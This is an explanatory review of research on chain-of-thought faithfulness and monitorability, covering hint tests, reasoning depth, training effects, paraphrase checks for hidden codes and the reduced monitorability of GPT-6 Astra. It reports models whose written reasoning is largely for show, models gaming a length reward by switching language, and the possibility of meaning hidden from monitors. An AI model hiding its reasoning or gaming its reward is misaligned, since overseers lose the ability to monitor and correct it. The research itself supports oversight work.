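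One common test of faithfulness adds a misleading hint to a question and checks whether the model says the hint influenced its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that results varied greatly with the model and the type of hint. It also describes a study in which the last 15–30% of a chain had less and less influence on the answer, and another in which models' activations showed that they had often settled on an answer early, so the later text was largely for show.

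These findings are compatible with the argument about depth, according to which a model needs to write out its reasoning only when the computation is too long to fit in one pass. A hint can change an answer in a few steps, so its influence need not appear in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 of tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning, and on those tasks the models struggled to hide what they were doing. The text is therefore better evidence when the model depends on it, so anyone who wants to rely on a chain of thought should first check whether the model can do the task without one.

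Training can also change how much information passes through the text. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines an unfaithful chain of thought as one that information bypasses between the question and the answer, and finds that training models against such shortcuts is promising. If this works on large models, some of the unfaithfulness results from engineering choices.

Other kinds of training have had mixed effects. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) notes that rewarding only correct answers made chains more faithful at first, but the improvement then stopped. In one study, penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, though the models learned to game their reward by reasoning in Chinese. In another, penalizing chains above a set length reduced monitorability on toy tasks. *Reward Misspecification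 Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly chosen reward can also reduce monitorability. None of this training changes the measured depth, so two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how much their text reveals.

Researchers also test for meaning hidden in the wording by paraphrasing a model's reasoning and checking whether its performance suffers. If the model uses only the ordinary meaning of the words, a good paraphrase should make no difference. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording can moderately reduce performance, partly because it removes expressions of doubt that the model was using. They also cite evidence from Anthropic that models cope with some paraphrasing after extra training. Moderate losses are weak evidence of a hidden code, since a paraphrase can also lose ordinary meaning.

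### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Much of the gap closed when the two models wrote chains of similar length, but Astra's text remained less revealing in a few tests. Monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

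The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra and Sol solve competition mathematics problems in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps. It estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra's figure might be too high, because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

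A change of architecture may have contributed to the fall. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) describes a report by The Information that part of Astra uses looped layers. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues report that he also said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They consider the cause of the fall unclear but think greater depth could be a significant part of it.

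A model can become able to do eight times as much in one forward pass without becoming eight times as deep, because training can make better use of the same layers. Sheffield and colleagues describe a method that teaches a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass without changing its depth. Depth limits how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but models of the same depth can differ in how much they accomplish within that limit.

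The limit is a design choice, because engineers decide whether a model writes text between rounds of computation or loops without writing. Kahn mentions studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing, so a company that insists on written steps might have to spend more, much as it would for sparse weights. Even with written steps, each forward pass would be as hard to explain as before. Between one token and the next, Gemma 3 27B performs roughly 50 billion operations in a chain up to 11,662 steps deep, and its chain of thought contains only the resulting token.
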